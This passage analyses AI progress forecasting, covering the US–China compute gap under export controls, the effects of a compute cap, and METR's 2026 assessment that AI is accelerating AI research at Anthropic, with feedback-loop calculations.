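Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates that in 2027 the United States will have six or seven times as much computing power installed as Chinese firms can use, unless the rules become much stricter. Suppose a Chinese developer has a sixth of its American rival's compute and equally good algorithms, and the rival's effective compute grows tenfold a year. (Multiplying the recent growth in installed chips by Whitfill and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress gives slightly more.) The Chinese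 developer would then reach each level of effective compute about nine months after its rival.

Chinese developers have adapted to the shortage. DeepSeek trained its V3 model of December 2024 on a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the first American rules. The chip had slower connections to other chips, so DeepSeek wrote its own software to work around them. Other responses include using Chinese-made chips, renting American ones in overseas data centres, smuggling, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* adds that these constraints, together with government policy, have led Chinese developers to compete on other kinds of progress. A single measure of the gap at the frontier may miss some of that progress.

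Reports on the gap between US and Chinese AI models changed direction during 2026. In July, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) described it as narrowing. That month Anthropic said Chinese rivals were closing the gap rapidly through unauthorised distillation, and asked for tighter export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Anthropic competes with those companies, so its explanation isn't neutral. By late November, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat* (Ahmed, 2026) said Chinese models might fall as much as nine months behind, citing export controls, still-maturing chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

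The calculation also gave nine months, but the agreement means little, since national totals are a poor guide to what one developer has. Even an exact measurement would not establish the cause. Suppose the Chinese developer turns out to be six months behind. With effective compute growing tenfold a year, that is a 3.2-fold shortfall, whereas the chip count implied a sixfold one. Something has made up a factor of about 1.9. The table shows three explanations and what each implies about two further policies, assuming that the developer can't replace what it loses.

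| What made up the difference | Lag if the US cuts off uncounted chips | Lag if distillation stops |
|---|---|---|
| Smuggled or rented chips that nobody counted | 9 months | 6 months |
| More efficient algorithms | 6 months | 6 months |
| Distillation | 6 months | 9 months |

All three explanations fit the six-month gap perfectly, so the gap alone can't show which is right. This is the identification problem Koopmans described. To tell the explanations apart, we need one cause to change while the others stay the same. In November 2026 the US government restricted the renting of American chips in overseas data centres and added licence requirements for five countries from which chips often reach China. That could have been a useful test of the explanation in the table's first row. But the crackdown on distillation came at about the same time, so if the gap now widens, both changes will be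 plausible causes.

Chinese developers also have to guess what the rules will be. Rhodium considers two paths for American policy. If the government takes a more commercial approach, the ratio of American to Chinese compute falls from 7 in 2027 to between 3 and 5 by 2030. If it enforces strict controls, the ratio doubles from 6 to 12 in 2027 and is between 5 and 17 by 2030, depending mainly on how many chips China can make for itself. Rhodium thinks a muddled policy between the two is most likely. Sims argued that people rarely believe a new rule will last, and these controls seem to fit his description better than Lucas's permanent rule. Opponents also argue that the controls speed up the growth of China's own chip industry. If so, a forecaster can't treat future Chinese compute as an exogenous input, because it depends on the policy she is trying to evaluate.

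The episode supports the premise that developers change their methods when they expect less compute, but it doesn't show how much the relation between compute and capability shifted. It may also be a misleading guide to a worldwide cap. Chinese developers could copy ideas and train on outputs that American companies had produced with far more compute. Under a worldwide cap, developers would have no unrestricted rival to learn from, but all of them, including those with the most researchers, would have a reason to look for more efficient algorithms.

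### What a compute cap requires

Predicting the effect of a cap on compute requires a forecast that includes compute, but it may not require a model of the whole industry. McKay and Wolf used a few measured responses instead of a full model by assuming that people care only about the path of interest rates, not the rule that sets them. The equivalent assumption for AI is that a cap matters only through the amount of compute it leaves available.

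Under that assumption, Whitfill and colleagues reduce the problem to one ratio, the past growth of the time horizon divided by the past growth of compute. Whether one ratio is enough depends on what the cap covers. For example, a cap might leave compute at a tenth of what it would have been, when the horizon would otherwise double every seven months. If the cap covers only training runs, so that experiments continue as before, the estimates used in one of their checks imply a horizon about 35% as long as it would have been, a delay of roughly 10 months. If the cap also covers experiments, algorithms eventually fall behind too, and the horizon is about 13% as long, a delay of roughly 20 months.

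Calculating the 10-month figure requires only the gain from training compute, which researchers can measure by comparing models of different sizes. AI forecasters have an advantage over economists here, because a developer can train the same kind of model with ten different amounts of compute and change nothing else, while a central bank cannot rerun the same year at ten interest rates. Calculating the 20-month figure also requires knowing how algorithms respond when researchers have less compute for experiments, which comparing finished models cannot show. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff et al., 2026) lists data that companies could publish to help, including how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending among staff, experiments and running models.

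Without such data, looking at what happened to capability when compute growth slowed can mislead, because companies decide how much to spend partly by how well their models are doing. Suppose investors lose interest in 2028 because progress has been disappointing. Compute growth and progress will then both be slow, even if the extra compute would have achieved nothing. Alexander distinguishes between conditional and causal questions for forecasts in general. Asking what will happen if compute growth slows is a conditional question, and the answer takes into account all the reasons it might slow. A government wants to know the effect of slowing it, which is a causal question.

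Alexander reports that the Forecasting Research Institute is studying how well AI systems handle this difference by having them forecast games of Freeciv, a strategy game about building a civilization. A researcher can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what follows. Rudebusch's simulated economies allowed the same kind of check. Success in either simulation is encouraging only to the extent that the real world works similarly.

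### A trend that nobody steers

Edge and Gürkaynak argued that even a correct model may forecast inflation badly when policy is good, because the central bank pushes inflation back toward its target. No authority does this to AI capability, so if a compute-based model keeps missing, the model or its inputs are probably wrong. A bad forecasting record should therefore count more heavily against a model of AI than it did against a model of inflation during the Great Moderation.

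That could change. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for the industry to slow its improvement of its models, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. If governments limited how fast capabilities could improve and developers complied, progress would follow the limit. A forecaster who simply projected progress at that rate would be right every year, but her record would be no guide to what would happen if governments lifted the limit.

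The steady rise in AI capability also makes its causes harder to separate. Economists have seen inflation rise and fall many times under several kinds of policy, whereas AI capability has only risen, over a few years in which compute, spending and research staff also rose. Even with 156 quarters of data, Smets and Wouters could not identify some of their model's parameters.

Measures of AI progress are also less settled than measures of the economy. Statisticians sometimes redefine national income, but they can usually recalculate past figures on the new definition. METR has had more trouble doing this with old AI models. Newsroom America notes that METR's November 2026 update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, including one in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Reinforcement learning is easiest when a computer can check the answer, so models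 may improve much faster on checkable tasks than on tasks that require judgement. Cunningham and colleagues similarly distinguish narrow from broad capabilities, and consider the possibility that AI keeps getting better at AI research without improving as fast at other valuable work. One trend line can't represent both kinds of progress, so a forecaster who extends the narrow one may badly misjudge the economy even if the predicted test results are correct.

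### When AI speeds up AI research

Economists usually look for the cause of a break outside the series, in events like a new law or an oil shock. AI can also change its own rate of growth, because developers use it to do research. The two-equation economy had feedback too, but each round of spending was smaller than the last. Nobody knows yet whether each round of AI progress will also be smaller than the one before.

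The best evidence so far is METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic. It led the AI Futures Project to change its forecasts sharply. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at the company from August 12 to October 29. According to Bot Mutiny, they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

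METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast wouldn't be surprising. The estimate from Anthropic's index was 1.9, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the figure to 1.4. METR said this difference might arise because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

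The cause of the acceleration is less certain than the acceleration itself. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but it thought other factors had probably contributed in late 2025. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR wrote that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other developers move faster. Readers can therefore check parts of the case for an acceleration, but they mostly have to rely on METR's judgement about its cause.

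In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. According to Chan and Huamani, METR also found that Anthropic's public August risk report had understated the acceleration.

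Doubling the pace of overall progress would require a much larger increase in research work. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from METR's estimate. If compute and algorithms had each supplied half of the growth in effective compute, and compute kept its old pace, algorithms would have to improve three times as fast to double the total, or two and a half times as fast if they had supplied two thirds. Cotra uses a range of two to three to allow for uncertainty about the speed-up and its cause. She then assumes that algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' work and on compute for experiments, with its pace proportional to the square root of each. Without extra compute, the work would have to rise by the square of the speed-up, or four to nine times. She raises this to about ten times because ideas have become harder to find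 in the meantime. Anthropic staff had informally reported a speed-up of about twelve times.

The square root is a structural assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. If research needed compute and labour in fixed proportions, no amount of extra labour would have helped. In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) takes the doubling as evidence against fixed proportions, because labour growth had accelerated and compute growth hadn't. If METR is right about the cause, Whitfill and colleagues' assumption that only compute limits research no longer holds at Anthropic, and their forecast of a slowdown from 2028 becomes less reliable.

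Because of METR's report, Davidson, who built one of the earlier compute-based models, now strongly expects AI to automate AI research sooner than he had thought. He is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating without more compute. That would require a more capable AI to supply more research labour, the labour to increase total research effort, and the effort to produce a still more capable AI.

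He now thinks capability affects labour much more strongly than he had believed. Labour also seems to affect total effort more strongly, but compute could still become a bottleneck later, and some better algorithms might work only in larger training runs. He raised his estimate of how much capability the effort produces only a little, because part of the recent speed-up came from reinforcement learning, which was an unusually easy way to make progress. A reader who doubts that AI caused the speed-up should raise that last estimate by more, since the speed-up must then have another cause.

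Cunningham and colleagues work out when such a loop would sustain itself. Suppose that making algorithms 1% better slows further progress by 0.8%, because the remaining ideas are harder to find, but also speeds up research by 0.5%, because AI becomes more capable. Progress then slows by 0.3% unless developers add staff or chips. If AI's contribution is 1% instead, progress speeds up by 0.2%, and the next improvement comes sooner than the last without extra staff or chips.

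In their rough calculation, the loop sustains itself if each additional point on Epoch's index raises research productivity by at least 15%. They estimated that each point had raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, that would multiply productivity by 2.4, compared with the 4 needed to sustain the loop. They published this in September 2026, before METR's assessment, and said that the gain per point had been rising. The loop could also pass the threshold for a while and then fall back below it if research ran short of compute, data or human judgement.

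Cotra points out that AI has to contribute more each month just to keep progress at its faster pace, because faster progress uses up the easier ideas sooner and companies can't hire people much more quickly than before. If METR is right about the cause, a forecaster who extends the straight line since October 2025 is assuming, perhaps without realizing it, that AI's contribution to research will keep growing. The trend will bend down if that growth is too slow and up if it is faster than needed, even if policy doesn't change.
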